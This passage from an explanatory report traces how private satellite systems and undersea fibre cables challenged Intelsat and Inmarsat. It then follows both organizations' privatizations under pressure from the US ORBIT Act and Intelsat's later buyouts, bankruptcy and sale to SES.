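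Domestic satellites came next. Canada and Australia set up national satellite companies, Telesat and AUSSAT, which could serve neighbouring countries but could not compete with Intelsat for traffic between countries, according to the OECD's *Satellite Communication* (1995). In the early 1970s the United States opened its domestic market to almost any company, and more than half a dozen systems followed. By 1990 a private business line from New York to Los Angeles could cost less than a third as much as a comparable line to London. Hahn and Kroszner attributed this to competition, but some of the difference arose because an international line also had to pass through a foreign telephone monopoly.

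In 1981 the FCC let US, Canadian and Mexican domestic satellites carry some traffic across borders. Regional systems were also being set up. European telephone administrations created Eutelsat, Arab countries created Arabsat, and Indonesia's Palapa satellites also served nearby countries. All three passed Intelsat's consultation. Intelsat found that the European and Arab systems would divert little of its traffic. Palapa linked remote places in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where a connection through Intelsat would have cost too much.

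Hahn and Kroszner argued that Intelsat was lenient with regional satellite systems because its own members ran them. That probably helped, but these systems also posed less of a threat than a private satellite over the Atlantic, which was aimed at Intelsat's busiest market. The regional systems covered short distances, and many of their customers would not have used Intelsat anyway.

### Washington allows private rivals

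Orion Satellite applied to the FCC in March 1983 for permission to build a private international system. International Satellite, RCA, Cygnus and PanAmSat followed by the end of May 1984, and Financial Satellite applied a year later. The 1962 US law allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them, so the President had to decide whether these systems met that test.

In November 1984, President Reagan determined that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat's (Reagan Library, *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, 1984). The order committed the United States to consult Intelsat about each system the FCC licensed. His administration also protected Intelsat's main source of revenue by barring the new companies from connecting to public telephone and telegraph networks. They could still sell television links and private business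 networks.

In 1985 the FCC spelled out this ban. A company could use a private satellite for calls between its own offices, but it had to set up its switchboard so that employees could not pass those calls on to the public network. A corporate official had to swear to this in writing. The FCC also barred customers from avoiding the ban by storing data on a computer and sending it on later. It relied on foreign telephone administrations to enforce the ban at their end, and they had strong reasons to do so.

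With these limits in place, the FCC concluded that private systems would not harm Intelsat. It chose to license the companies before other governments had agreed to deal with them. Philip Trezise, a researcher on foreign economic policy, had advised the opposite in a paper he filed together with a study by COMSAT's lawyers. He argued that Washington would get more competition, and less trouble with its allies, if it negotiated before issuing licences. The FCC replied that other countries remained free to set their own policies. Because they were, each company had to win over foreign telephone monopolies one by one.

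### PanAmSat

René Anselmo, who ran a Spanish-language television network in the United States, founded PanAmSat with his own money in 1984 after struggling to find satellite service at a reasonable price. The company launched its first satellite in June 1988, four years after applying for a licence, but could not sell all of the satellite's capacity at once. According to Johnson, by late 1988 the consultations had cleared 5 of its 24 transponders for service with Latin America and 6 for service across the Atlantic.

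By 1990 PanAmSat had agreements with nine Latin American countries. Hahn and Kroszner reported that Intelsat created new types of television and business service in the same region, priced far below its earlier services. They accused it of predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out a competitor. They argued that Intelsat could afford this because its monopoly on telephone calls paid for the satellites.

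The charge is hard to test because it depends on which costs count. Much of Intelsat's capacity was unused, so serving one more customer cost it almost nothing. A newcomer that had to pay for a whole satellite might be unable to match a price that covered only this extra cost. Hahn and Kroszner thought the price should reflect the cost of building and launching the satellites. Johnson thought only the extra cost should count, because a higher minimum price would have stopped Intelsat from competing and left that capacity unused.

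In 1989 PanAmSat sued COMSAT, accusing it of working with other Signatories through Intelsat to suppress competition. A federal court in New York dismissed the case because COMSAT shared Intelsat's immunity when it acted as a Signatory. An appeals court agreed but let PanAmSat sue COMSAT for what it had done as an ordinary telecommunications company. In September 1996 the lower court also dismissed that claim, for lack of evidence. The courts therefore never examined what the Signatories had done together on Intelsat's Board.

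Orion planned a larger system for the Atlantic, with 88 transponders, compared with the roughly 210 Intelsat was using there. In July 1989 Intelsat found for the first time that a proposed system would cause it significant economic harm. It let Orion proceed after the United States and Britain promised that Orion would not expand beyond the services it had asked for. An adverse finding could not block Orion, but it gave the other members a way to limit it.

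The restrictions loosened in the 1990s. In 1992 Intelsat decided that competitors could offer any service except basic telephone calls without causing it significant harm, and it later allowed them to carry some calls too. A State Department official told GAO that this resulted from American pressure. In 1994 Inmarsat's members agreed to presume that no satellite system could harm it economically. The FCC planned to lift its ban on connecting to public networks by January 1997.

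Technical consultation could still serve a commercial purpose. Columbia Communications, another American competitor, was leasing capacity on a NASA satellite near a position that Intelsat wanted. Intelsat found that the satellite would cause unacceptable interference, but the FCC concluded in 1996 that Intelsat had also considered how much the position was worth. COMSAT denied this. The FCC gave Columbia temporary permission to continue.

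By 1996 PanAmSat had four satellites and nearly global coverage. It had almost 200 standard-size transponders, while Intelsat had about 1,300. PanAmSat asked the FCC to release COMSAT's telephone customers from their long-term contracts when the ban on connecting to public networks ended, because otherwise few of them would be free to switch. COMSAT opposed the request and pointed out that PanAmSat could have bid when the contracts came up for renegotiation in 1993 and 1994. But the ban still applied to much of the telephone market at that time.

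### Undersea fibre

Copper cables had competed with satellites from the start. From 1971 the FCC required AT&T to divide its transatlantic calls between cable and satellite in reasonable proportion, which meant roughly half each over the North Atlantic. This guaranteed Intelsat a large share of the traffic even when AT&T would have preferred to use its own cables. The FCC dropped the rule in 1988, partly because Intelsat no longer needed it.

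Fibre-optic cables changed the competition because they could carry so many calls. In 1986, the transatlantic cables could together carry 11,435 voice circuits. The first transatlantic fibre cable, TAT-8, was nearing completion at the end of 1988, and Johnson calculated that it could in theory carry about all the traffic expected between the United States and Western Europe in 1990. The next one, TAT-9, would have twice the capacity of TAT-8, and work was already under way on a private cable across the Atlantic and another across the Pacific.

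These cables served the routes where Intelsat earned most of its money. At the end of 1987, 58 per cent of its full-time circuits linked the United States or Canada with Western Europe, Japan, Hong Kong or South Korea. Callers also preferred cable because it avoided the delay and echo of a satellite call and was harder to tap.

A telephone company that owned part of a cable had already paid for its circuits, so using another one cost it almost nothing. But for each additional satellite circuit, it had to pay Intelsat a monthly fee. Intelsat charged $390 a month for a half-circuit from 1981, and in 1987 it offered a rate of $370 to customers who signed up for five years. At that rate, a full circuit cost $8,880 a year.

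Digital equipment also threatened Intelsat's income, because it let a customer fit about four calls onto one digital half-circuit, which cost $450 a month. Four of the older half-circuits cost $1,480, so Intelsat would lose about 70 per cent of its revenue from a customer that switched, unless the lower cost led to more calls.

Fibre cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. Intelsat's telephone business kept growing, but more slowly than the market. By COMSAT's account, its share of the US market for international telephone service fell from about 34 per cent in 1987–88 to 25 per cent in 1996. Because many cable owners were also Intelsat Signatories, cable competition reduced prices less than the new capacity might suggest. A monopoly that owned part of both a cable and Intelsat could move calls between them and charge its callers the same as before.

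### Equal prices under strain

Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, while a rival could choose its routes. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Intelsat has 8,000 circuits on busy routes, which cost it $5,000 each per year, and 2,000 on quiet routes, which cost $20,000 each because the satellites there carry fewer calls. Its costs total $80 million a year, so it charges $8,000 for every circuit.

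A rival with the same costs builds a satellite for the busy routes only and charges $6,000 per circuit, making a profit of $1,000 on each. Intelsat's costs stay at $80 million even if customers leave, because its satellites are already in orbit.

| Intelsat's response | Busy-route price | Quiet-route price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its price and lose half of its busy-route circuits | $8,000 | $8,000 | $32 million short |
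| Raise the price for the remaining 6,000 circuits to cover costs | $13,333 | $13,333 | More customers leave |
| Match the rival everywhere and keep all its customers | $6,000 | $6,000 | $20 million short |
| Match the rival on busy routes only | $6,000 | $16,000 | Costs covered, but quiet routes pay double |

Intelsat would have had to break its equal-price rule to choose the last response. In 1985, according to the FCC, the Director General argued that the treaty ruled out different prices for different routes or regions and that the members would have to amend it. The US State Department thought Intelsat already had enough flexibility, because it could define a new type of service by its bandwidth, its reliability or the satellite that carried it. The Director General replied that this would introduce price differences indirectly.

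Tanzania and Cameroon formally proposed an amendment that would let Intelsat set prices by route to meet competition. The change was likely to make their own routes more expensive, but if Intelsat had lost the busy routes altogether, the countries that still depended on it would have had to cover even more of its costs.

US legislators worried that Intelsat would use route prices to undercut private companies. A provision printed in the U.S. Code (2011) required the Secretary of State to have COMSAT obtain revenue and cost figures from Intelsat, so that officials could check whether its route prices reflected costs. Johnson advised Intelsat to stop averaging its prices worldwide and set them according to the competition on each route. He thought the existing rule allowed some of this, but perhaps not enough for the 1990s.

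### Did busy routes support poor countries?

Intelsat's defenders accused private companies of taking the profitable routes and leaving it with the rest. In the example they would be right, because the rival's whole advantage comes from the difference in cost between busy and quiet routes. If every circuit had cost Intelsat $8,000, a rival with the same costs would have lost money charging $6,000, and only a more efficient one could have made a profit at that price.

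The dispute therefore depended on whether busy routes paid for quiet ones. Hahn and Kroszner pointed to the studies that had failed to find such a subsidy, and to PanAmSat's nine Latin American agreements. They argued, in effect, that a private company could not have offered those countries something better if Intelsat was already selling to them below cost. The agreements are weaker evidence than they seem, because PanAmSat could not carry ordinary telephone calls to and from the United States. It won customers for television and business networks, for which its satellites were better suited.

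State Department officials said that many developing countries did not believe private companies would serve them. A Treasury official answered that no private company had ever refused service to any country. But a company can keep customers away without refusing them, by charging high prices or not covering their region. GAO listed nine private systems that broadcast television in Asia in 1996 and only two in Africa. Some of the Asian systems were partly owned by governments or telephone companies.

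Even if the subsidy existed, losing it might not have raised call prices much, because Intelsat's charge was a small part of the bill. If Intelsat had doubled its price on quiet routes, as in the last row of the table, a caller would have paid at most 8 per cent more, on Pelton's estimate.

The critics also denied that satellites were a natural monopoly. Hahn and Kroszner argued that only a single satellite was one, and that once the world needed several, different companies could own them. Their argument goes a little too far, because a global company also needs spares and coverage of every ocean. Leonard Waverman, in a study that GAO cites, estimated that such a company would need at least seven or eight satellites to operate efficiently. On that estimate, Intelsat's 24 satellites could have supported three companies. A monopoly may well have made sense when three satellites covered the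 world, but that justification had disappeared by the 1990s.

### GAO's two reviews

Two committees of the US Congress asked GAO to investigate these complaints. Its July 1996 review considered how different ways of breaking up or reforming the two organizations would affect competition. Its October review looked more broadly at what kept competitors out. GAO interviewed government officials, COMSAT, satellite companies, broadcasters and business users, and compared the number and size of satellite systems. It could not get usable figures on prices and costs, and it did not interview customers of foreign Signatories or check each country's rules. It therefore could not say firmly whether any market Intelsat served was competitive.

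GAO found that the main obstacle for competitors was access to national markets. A competitor could raise money and launch a satellite, but it could not do business in a country that refused it a licence. This mattered more for some services than for others.

| Market | Main competitors | Position in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| International telephone calls | Fibre cables | Strong competition on routes with good cable links, weak elsewhere |
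| Regional television | Domestic, regional and private satellites | Broadcasters had a choice of suppliers |
| Television across oceans | PanAmSat and a few others | Intelsat still dominant |
| Global mobile service | None yet | Inmarsat was the only supplier |

Broadcasters told GAO that they chose regional satellites mainly by how many antennas could receive the signal, and many preferred newer systems to Intelsat's all-purpose satellites. They used Intelsat for links across oceans and for service they needed at short notice. Intelsat had spare capacity and earth stations in more than 136 countries, while its competitors had sold most of their capacity on long contracts.

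Intelsat's lead in transoceanic television was shrinking. The Brattle Group, a consultancy that had worked for COMSAT, estimated that Intelsat's share of video traffic to and from the United States fell from 80 per cent in 1993 to just under 50 per cent in 1996. GAO warned that the estimate counted only capacity in use. Intelsat probably had more spare capacity than its competitors, so the estimate may understate its strength.

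Having many competitors did not guarantee lower prices. Governments or telephone monopolies owned many of the regional systems, and some of those owners were also Intelsat Signatories. Several broadcasters said satellite television links cost far more in Europe than in most other places, although Europe had more government-owned systems than any other region on GAO's list.

COMSAT rejected much of this. It said the growth of other satellite systems proved that competitors could get in. It also said Intelsat and Inmarsat were burdened by having to serve everyone at equal prices and by slow decision-making, because so many countries had to agree. The private companies replied that Intelsat could move quickly when it wanted to, since it expected to order a satellite for home television in Asia in three months, though 6 to 12 months was normal. But many Signatories also thought the old structure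 was holding their business back. In 1997 Gleason told the Senate that both organizations now saw private systems and undersea cables as enough of a threat to consider restructuring.

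## Why and how were they privatized?

Inmarsat and Intelsat became private companies mainly because their largest investors no longer wanted to finance satellites through a treaty organization and their members expected competition to make that structure a handicap. Inmarsat transferred its business to a British company in April 1999. Intelsat's members agreed in 1998 to give some satellites to a new company, and moved nearly everything else into a private company in July 2001. The US Congress passed a law in March 2000 to force both privatizations, but by then Inmarsat had completed its transfer and Intelsat had announced its decision. Small intergovernmental bodies remained to protect distress calls at sea and service to poorer countries.

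### ICO, Inmarsat's mobile-phone affiliate

In 1989 Inmarsat's first Director General, Olof Lundberg, told the Assembly that the organization needed a new structure to act more commercially. Sagar, who was a senior lawyer at Inmarsat, gives this account in *The Privatization of Inmarsat* (1998). The Assembly set up a working group in 1991, and for two years members discussed changes within the treaty, such as letting some Signatories voluntarily invest more.

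Handheld satellite phones then interrupted this work. Private companies such as Iridium and Globalstar were planning to offer them worldwide, and Inmarsat was designing its own service, which needed a lot of capital from the Signatories. Some Signatories refused to pay their shares because they thought the project too risky without limited liability. Others mainly served ships and had little interest in phones for use on land. Some governments also objected to Inmarsat using its tax exemption and maritime income to compete with private companies.

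According to Gleason, six large Signatories, including COMSAT, proposed a wholly independent company, but many smaller ones opposed this. As a compromise, they set up ICO Global Communications, a private limited-liability company owned mainly by Inmarsat and its Signatories. The treaty did not explicitly allow Inmarsat to create a company, but in December 1994 the Assembly decided that it could.

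ICO's first share sale raised $1.4 billion. GAO found that Inmarsat held about a tenth of ICO's votes and the Signatories that invested directly held well over 70 per cent. Outside investors could hold no more than 30 per cent. Rivals objected that many of ICO's owners also controlled licences and telephone networks in their own countries, so they could admit ICO and keep others out. By 1997 only 37 of Inmarsat's 80 member countries had firmly committed in world trade negotiations to open their markets to mobile satellite services.

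Signatories also earned a return of about 17 per cent on the money they put into ICO through Inmarsat. If Inmarsat supplied a tenth of the $1.4 billion, this return came to about $24 million a year. Inmarsat's existing customers presumably paid for it, since ICO had no customers or revenue yet.

The United States agreed to ICO only on conditions meant to keep it separate from Inmarsat. ICO could not use Inmarsat's name, immunities, frequencies or orbital positions, and Inmarsat could not subsidize it. The Assembly accepted many of these conditions. But in September 1995, the State and Commerce Departments told the FCC that ICO's founding documents did not fully bind it to the conditions, and asked the FCC to delay COMSAT's part of the investment. ICO's shareholders amended the documents in 1996. A year later, Gleason noted that nobody had tested whether the conditions were enforceable.

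ICO solved the problem of paying for handheld phones, but it became a competitor that Inmarsat partly owned. Signatories also remained reluctant to invest in Inmarsat itself. Early in 1996 the Council dropped a plan for a satellite navigation service because many Signatories would not put in more capital under the existing structure. Two large Signatories said they would not pay for a fourth generation of satellites through Inmarsat.

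### Inmarsat becomes a company

At its meeting in February and March 1996, the Assembly decided that Inmarsat urgently needed a new structure to stay commercially viable. It asked the Council to consider outside investors, an end to tax exemption, and a board whose members would have to act in Inmarsat's interest. At the time, Council members could vote for whatever suited their own Signatory (Gregson 1996, *Inmarsat Considers Changes to Allow It to Be Better Competitor*).

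The Assembly also set five principles for any new structure: continued distress services, access without discrimination, service wherever people needed it, peaceful purposes and fair competition. It insisted on preserving Inmarsat's intergovernmental character and rejected an American proposal to study complete privatization.

Members considered four structures over the next two years:

- **A subsidiary for new services**, with the treaty organization continuing to run the old ones. Few members supported this, partly because it might produce another ICO.
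- **A reformed treaty organization**, which did not go far enough for some important members.
- **A corporation created by treaty.** Legal experts doubted that courts in every country would recognize its investors' limited liability.
- **A company under national law**, with a small treaty organization to supervise its public duties.

Britain formally proposed the treaty amendments for a national company in February 1997. The Council voted that May but could not agree on when the company should sell shares to the public. Slightly more than half of the votes went to leaving the decision to the company's board, and slightly more than a third went to the American position, an immediate public sale. Approval required two thirds, so the supporters of an immediate sale could block the majority's plan. COMSAT owned about 23 per cent of Inmarsat and needed only about 10 more percentage points from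 its allies for a blocking share.

Signatories could not trade their investment shares freely, and any that left received only book value. Large investors therefore wanted a stock market listing so that they could sell at a market price. Smaller ones wanted to delay the listing because new investors would dilute their holdings. After a six-month deadlock, the members agreed that the company would work towards a public offering within about two years.

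Signatories that owned earth stations had used the Council to set the prices they paid, and would lose that control to the new company. They therefore demanded a contract as a condition of privatization. It guaranteed them existing services at steadily falling prices for five years and barred the company from competing with them for users during that time. Sagar thought the contract might limit the company's business, though it did not restrict new services.

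Inmarsat's Assembly approved the privatization plan in April 1998. Ratifying the treaty amendments would take years, so in September the governments decided, without a vote, to apply them provisionally. Some countries' constitutions did not allow this without special legislation, so legal experts had proposed making the decision subject to each country's own laws. The transfer to a private company, first planned for 1 April 1999, took place on 15 April. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, described privatization as a way to ensure the organization's survival in a competitive market.

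### New Skies

Intelsat's members began by splitting off part of the organization. US officials had considered privatizing Intelsat immediately or dividing about two thirds of its assets among two or three competing companies. In 1996 they instead proposed moving about half of its satellites to one new company, with outsiders owning at least 80 per cent of it within three years. State Department officials told GAO that other members were unlikely to accept anything more ambitious.

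A group of American satellite companies wanted privatization to create at least two new companies and proposed that each Signatory could invest in only one of them. To do business with certain other countries, a Signatory might then have to open its own market to a company it had not invested in. Some of Intelsat's rivals preferred no reform to one that preserved Intelsat's privileged access to national markets, because privatization could then make it a stronger competitor.

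On 31 March 1998 the Assembly unanimously approved a much smaller spin-off, New Skies Satellites, based in The Hague. According to Satellite Today, Intelsat gave it five satellites in orbit, one under construction, their orbital positions and working capital. The five were about a fifth of Intelsat's 24 satellites the year before. Even with the sixth, New Skies had fewer than the seven or eight that Waverman thought an efficient global company needed, so it could do little by itself to reduce Intelsat's dominance.

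### The ORBIT Act

The US Congress was already considering a law to privatize both organizations. The main incentive, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act of 1998* (April 1998), was that Intelsat and Inmarsat would keep full access to the US market only if they privatized in a way that did not harm competition. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 16 in May 1998 (Wong 1998, in *2001*), but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

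A revised version of the House bill became law on 17 March 2000 as the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (U.S. Congress, 2000), or ORBIT Act. The Act dropped the bill's requirement that the organizations give up unused orbital positions. The bill would also have let COMSAT's customers renegotiate their contracts, but the Act protected existing contracts when it opened direct access to Intelsat. However, the Act set earlier deadlines for privatization than the House bill.

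| Original terms | Intelsat | Inmarsat |
|---|---|---|
| Privatize by | 1 April 2001 | 1 July 2000 |
| First public share sale | About 1 October 2001, or by the end of 2002 if the FCC allowed | About 1 October 2000, or by the end of 2001 if the FCC allowed |
| Ban on mergers | With New Skies, for 11 years after privatization | With ICO, for 15 years after privatization |
| Ownership by intergovernmental bodies | None | No more than minimal |

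Both new companies had to give up their immunities and preferential access to orbital positions. The public share sale had to substantially reduce the former Signatories' combined ownership, and most directors had to be independent of the former Signatories. The companies also had to be based in countries with effective competition laws that had opened their satellite markets under world trade rules.

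The FCC had to judge whether each privatization met these criteria. If one did not, the FCC had to restrict, refuse or revoke permission to provide "non-core" services to, from or within the United States. For Intelsat, the House bill had defined non-core services as everything except ordinary telephone calls and occasional television. For Inmarsat, the exceptions were distress calls and other existing ship and aircraft services that had no alternative provider. US national security and law enforcement agencies could keep the services they needed.

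Until the organizations privatized, the Act also barred them from providing additional services and required the United States to oppose their requests for new orbital positions for those services. Member countries outside the World Trade Organization faced pressure too. If one of them kept private satellite systems out of its market or failed to support privatization, the FCC could limit what American carriers paid its telephone company for connecting calls. This could hurt poorer countries that relied on such payments for hard currency.

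In August 2000 the European Commission warned that the Act might conflict with American trade commitments and that the European Union might bring a complaint if the United States used it against European interests. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), no dispute followed, because the FCC accepted how Intelsat privatized.

### The transfers of 1999 and 2001

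Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. Aviation Week's *Intelsat Parties agree to privatize by April 2001* reported that the member governments accepted the April 2001 deadline on condition that countries with no other international links kept their connections. If the governments agreed to that deadline as part of the 1999 decision, they had already chosen it before Congress set it for Intelsat.

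All 144 member governments approved the final plan in November 2000. They set the transfer for 18 July 2001 to give some members time to get approval from their legislatures, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000). The transfer date was 15 weeks after the date in the ORBIT Act, but two months before the transfer the FCC found that the plan met the Act's criteria, provided that a public share sale followed.

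| | Inmarsat | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 15 April 1999 | 18 July 2001 |
| Company | English holding and operating companies, based in London | Bermuda holding company with subsidiaries, including one in the United States |
| Investment shares | Exchanged for company shares without cash | Exchanged in proportion to investment |
| Immunities | Ended for the company | Ended for the company |
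| Satellite licences | United Kingdom | United States |
| Residual organization | IMSO | ITSO |
| Means of supervision | Contract and a special share | Contract |

Exchanging shares avoided having to find a buyer or set a price for the whole business. A Signatory with 4 per cent of Intelsat received about 4 per cent of the new company. COMSAT was the largest owner at the transfer, with 21.8 per cent, followed by India's Videsh Sanchar Nigam with 5.4 per cent and France Telecom with 4.2 per cent. Investors that were not Signatories received 13.9 per cent in total. Owners of the new company had limited liability.

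Inmarsat's members also added rules to prevent rapid changes in control. For the first year, shareholders could trade shares only with each other. No investor could own more than 15 per cent, although COMSAT could keep its stake of about 22 per cent for the time being. Up to 15 directors would run the company, three of them representing smaller shareholders or developing countries.

A treaty organization could operate satellites without a licence from any national regulator, but a company needed one. Inmarsat negotiated its licences with the British government, which was responsible under international treaties for the company's activities in space. In August 2000, the FCC approved American licences for the satellites Intelsat operated or planned in its two main frequency bands. These licences took effect only upon the transfer to the company (FCC 2003). The FCC also decided whether the privatization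 met American standards.

Like Inmarsat, Intelsat transferred its business before its treaty amendments formally came into force. Its member governments had approved the amendments in November 2000, but the amendments took effect only on 30 November 2004, more than three years after the transfer.

### Did competition force the change?

The Clinton administration and the managers of both organizations gave competition as the reason for privatizing, but neither organization was losing money. Intelsat's revenue grew 29 per cent between 1994 and 1996, to $911 million, and its surplus in 1996 was $341 million. Inmarsat's surplus was $137 million on revenue of $369 million. Each surplus was about 37 per cent of revenue, so competition was mainly a reason to expect financial trouble later.

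Falling prices threatened Intelsat more immediately than Inmarsat. According to Gleason's figures, the cost of building one transatlantic voice path fell from $3,600 on the first fibre cable, in 1988, to about $1,000 on a later one. But cables could not reach ships. Inmarsat was acting on forecasts about Iridium and Globalstar when its Assembly approved privatization in April 1998, as no company had yet begun a rival global mobile service.

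Warren Grace, then Inmarsat's Director General, gave three reasons for change: more flexible investment, faster decisions and fair competition. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005) says Intelsat's leaders also complained about slow decisions.

Inmarsat's privatization took longer than governments had needed to write the original treaty, which supports the complaint about slowness. But the 1997 deadlock arose because investors disagreed about when they could sell their shares, and meeting more often would not have settled that. The two-thirds rule then let a minority prolong the dispute.

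### Who would pay for new satellites?

Limits on raising capital explain Inmarsat's privatization better than Intelsat's. Some of Inmarsat's Signatories refused to pay for handheld phones, the navigation service and the next generation of satellites, but Intelsat could borrow cheaply. In January 1993 it sold $150 million of notes at 6.75 per cent. Seven months later PanAmSat had to pay 9.75 per cent on some of its debt and more than 11 per cent on the rest, although market rates had been falling.

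Large investors in both organizations also wanted privatization so that they could choose how much to invest and could sell their shares. Under the old rules COMSAT, which held 18 per cent of Intelsat in 1997, had to pay the same percentage of the cost of any new satellite, even if smaller members had overestimated the need for it. Converting to a company with tradable shares ended these compulsory payments. This motive also explains why the Inmarsat Council fought so hard over a public share sale.

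The Signatories' own privatization strengthened this motive. Wong listed reforms that opened telephone markets or privatized telephone companies in Europe, Japan, Australia and Latin America. Sagar found that support for full privatization at Inmarsat came mainly from rich countries that had large investments and had already privatized their telephone industries. Britain, one of these countries, proposed the model that succeeded.

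In 1997, however, the vast majority of Intelsat's Signatories were still state-owned, according to a study by Waverman that Gleason cited. The reforms therefore explain who led the campaign, but not why governments that still owned their telephone monopolies agreed to it. Those governments obtained guarantees of service, and their telephone companies received shares they could eventually sell.

### The Cold War and American pressure

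The end of the Cold War may have contributed to privatization, but the evidence is weak. The United States had created Intelsat partly as a counterweight to Soviet strength in space. Neither Gleason, who mentioned this motive, nor Sagar listed its disappearance among the reasons for reform. Inmarsat's history also counts against a Cold War explanation, because the Soviet Union helped found Inmarsat and it still privatized before Intelsat did. The end of the Cold War may have made American officials more willing to put competition ahead of a global alliance, but this effect is hard to distinguish from that of the free-market policy they had already adopted in 1984.

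The House committee and the private satellite companies thought the organizations would not privatize fairly without pressure. Mechanick (2003), in *Shark Attack in Space*, argued that Congress would have gotten much of what it wanted anyway, because lenders and stock exchanges would have demanded an independent company. He also thought the ORBIT Act needlessly antagonized Intelsat's other members. Mechanick had chaired Intelsat's Board, so he had reason to credit its members with the decision to privatize.

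The order of events supports Mechanick on the decision to privatize. Inmarsat's Assembly approved its plan about two weeks before the House voted on the 1998 bill, and the transfer took place 11 months before the ORBIT Act became law. The Act therefore cannot have caused Inmarsat's privatization or Intelsat's 1999 decision to privatize, although Congress was considering the bill in 1999 and Intelsat's members knew they might lose business in the United States.

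American pressure also began before the Act. U.S. officials had been proposing reforms for years, and in 1997 the United States, through COMSAT, had helped block the Inmarsat plan it disliked. In March 1998 Intelsat was giving up only a few satellites, but in 1999 it was planning full privatization. Between those dates, the House passed its bill, and Inmarsat's governments showed that a treaty organization could become a company. It is unclear from the dates alone which of these mattered more to Intelsat's members.

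Judging by the terms of the two settlements, the Act probably had more influence on the kind of company Intelsat became than on whether it became one. Before the Act existed, the United States opposed a special share for Inmarsat's residual organization, limits on how much one investor could own, and the company's use of the Inmarsat name, but Inmarsat's members adopted the share and the limits and let the company use the name free of charge. Intelsat's members needed FCC approval under the Act, and they met nearly all of its criteria, with the public share sale still to come.

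### Ships and poorer countries

Shipping authorities worried that a private company might neglect distress calls. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had helped create Inmarsat, and the main treaty on safety at sea named Inmarsat's satellites as part of the worldwide distress system. Inmarsat had begun launching satellites in 1996 that would last at least 13 years, so the distress service was in no immediate danger, but IMO wanted a guarantee that did not depend on the company's profits.

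Inmarsat's members protected its public service duties through a Public Services Agreement between the company and IMSO, the intergovernmental organization that remained after privatization. The agreement required the company to continue distress services and observe the other 1996 principles. IMSO could ask an English court to enforce most of these obligations. The company also had to pay £300,000 a year for IMSO's staff and provide a £100,000 fund for enforcement. IMSO held a special share that let it veto changes to the parts of the company's constitution that protected these duties.

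IMO's safety committee accepted these arrangements. The company could end the agreement once IMO allowed competing satellite systems to meet its requirements for distress calls. The original agreement lasted until September 2025, when the two sides replaced it with a new one, according to IMSO's *Public Service Agreement with Inmarsat* (2025).

Poorer countries feared that a company seeking profits would find their markets too small to serve. They would also lose influence, because they had one vote each in the Assembly but would own very few shares. Their concern about service had some basis. Waverman counted 73 countries, all of them developing and most in Africa, that relied entirely on satellites for their links with the rest of the world. He expected the number to fall to 50 at most by 2000.

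Waverman doubted that Intelsat's equal prices had helped callers in those countries, because state telephone monopolies set the final price. In 1994 COMSAT charged customers $236 for a ten-minute television link, including the earth station, while Pakistan charged $1,000 and Indonesia $1,700. Waverman concluded that competition would lower prices more than preserving Intelsat would.

Intelsat's members responded to the poorer countries' fears with another Public Services Agreement. According to FCC (2002), ITSO, the intergovernmental organization that remained, monitored whether the company met its duty to maintain worldwide coverage and connections. The company also had to honour Intelsat's earlier commitments to customers in countries that depended heavily on its satellites and had low incomes or few telephones.

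These duties were harder to define than the duty to carry distress calls. Gleason had called Intelsat's public obligations "less precise" than Inmarsat's, and said that Intelsat could do little to bring telephones to more people within a country. ITSO also had less power than IMSO. The ORBIT Act barred any intergovernmental organization from owning part of the new Intelsat, so ITSO had to rely on its contract with the company.

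## What happened to the companies and the public obligations afterwards?

Both companies changed hands several times. Private equity firms bought Inmarsat in 2003 and Intelsat in 2005. Intelsat borrowed heavily under its new owners, went bankrupt in 2020 and became part of SES, a rival based in Luxembourg, in 2025. Inmarsat avoided bankruptcy and has belonged to the American company Viasat since 2023. The public service agreements of 1999 and 2001 remained in force after these sales, but ITSO, which supervises Intelsat's obligations, nearly ran out of money in a dispute with the company. IMSO, its counterpart for Inmarsat, now supervises distress services from three suppliers.

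### Intelsat's sale and its debt

The ORBIT Act required Intelsat to sell shares to the public, but the FCC postponed the deadline to the end of 2002 because of poor market conditions. By May 2004, further extensions had moved it to June 2005. GAO reports that Intelsat registered for a share sale in March 2004 and withdrew two months later. In August 2004, its board agreed to sell the whole company to four private investors instead.

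A private sale would remove the former Signatories as owners, but the law required a public sale. In October 2004 Congress therefore changed the law to let Intelsat and Inmarsat skip the public sale if they certified that the former Signatories had given up much of their ownership and no longer controlled the company. In July 2005 Congress also removed the law's separate criteria for New Skies and some of its restrictions on Intelsat's successors.

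| Date | Event | Price or debt |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Apax, Apollo, Madison Dearborn and Permira buy Intelsat | About $5 billion, including debt |
| July 2006 | Intelsat buys PanAmSat | $3.2 billion, plus about as much in debt |
| February 2008 | BC Partners buys control of Intelsat | More than $16 billion, including debt |
| April 2013 | Intelsat lists its shares in New York | Debt of nearly $16 billion |
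| May 2020 | Intelsat files for bankruptcy | Debt of about $15 billion |
| February 2022 | Intelsat leaves bankruptcy | Debt of about $7.1 billion |
| July 2025 | SES buys Intelsat | $3.1 billion, or $5.0 billion including debt |

The sales of 2005 and 2008 were leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers borrow much of the price and the acquired company must repay the debt. Intelsat suited this method because its customers signed long contracts and its satellites cost little to run once in orbit, so lenders could count on a steady income. The treaty organization had been allowed to borrow only in exceptional circumstances, but the company had no such limit.

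Intelsat's purchase of PanAmSat, its first private rival, raised its debt to about $11 billion, and the 2008 buyout raised it further. In 2019 Intelsat had revenue of about $2.1 billion and owed more than half of that in interest. Its debt was roughly ten times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

Intelsat filed for bankruptcy on 13 May 2020. The FCC was moving part of the C band, the frequencies Intelsat used to deliver television in the United States, to mobile phone networks. It offered Intelsat up to $4.87 billion for clearing the band early, but Intelsat first had to spend more than $1 billion on new satellites and equipment, and it was too deep in debt to borrow that easily.

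The court approved a plan in December 2021. According to the FCC's *Order* (2022), creditors exchanged about $8 billion of debt for shares, which left the company owing $7.125 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm PIMCO became the largest owner, with about 33 per cent.

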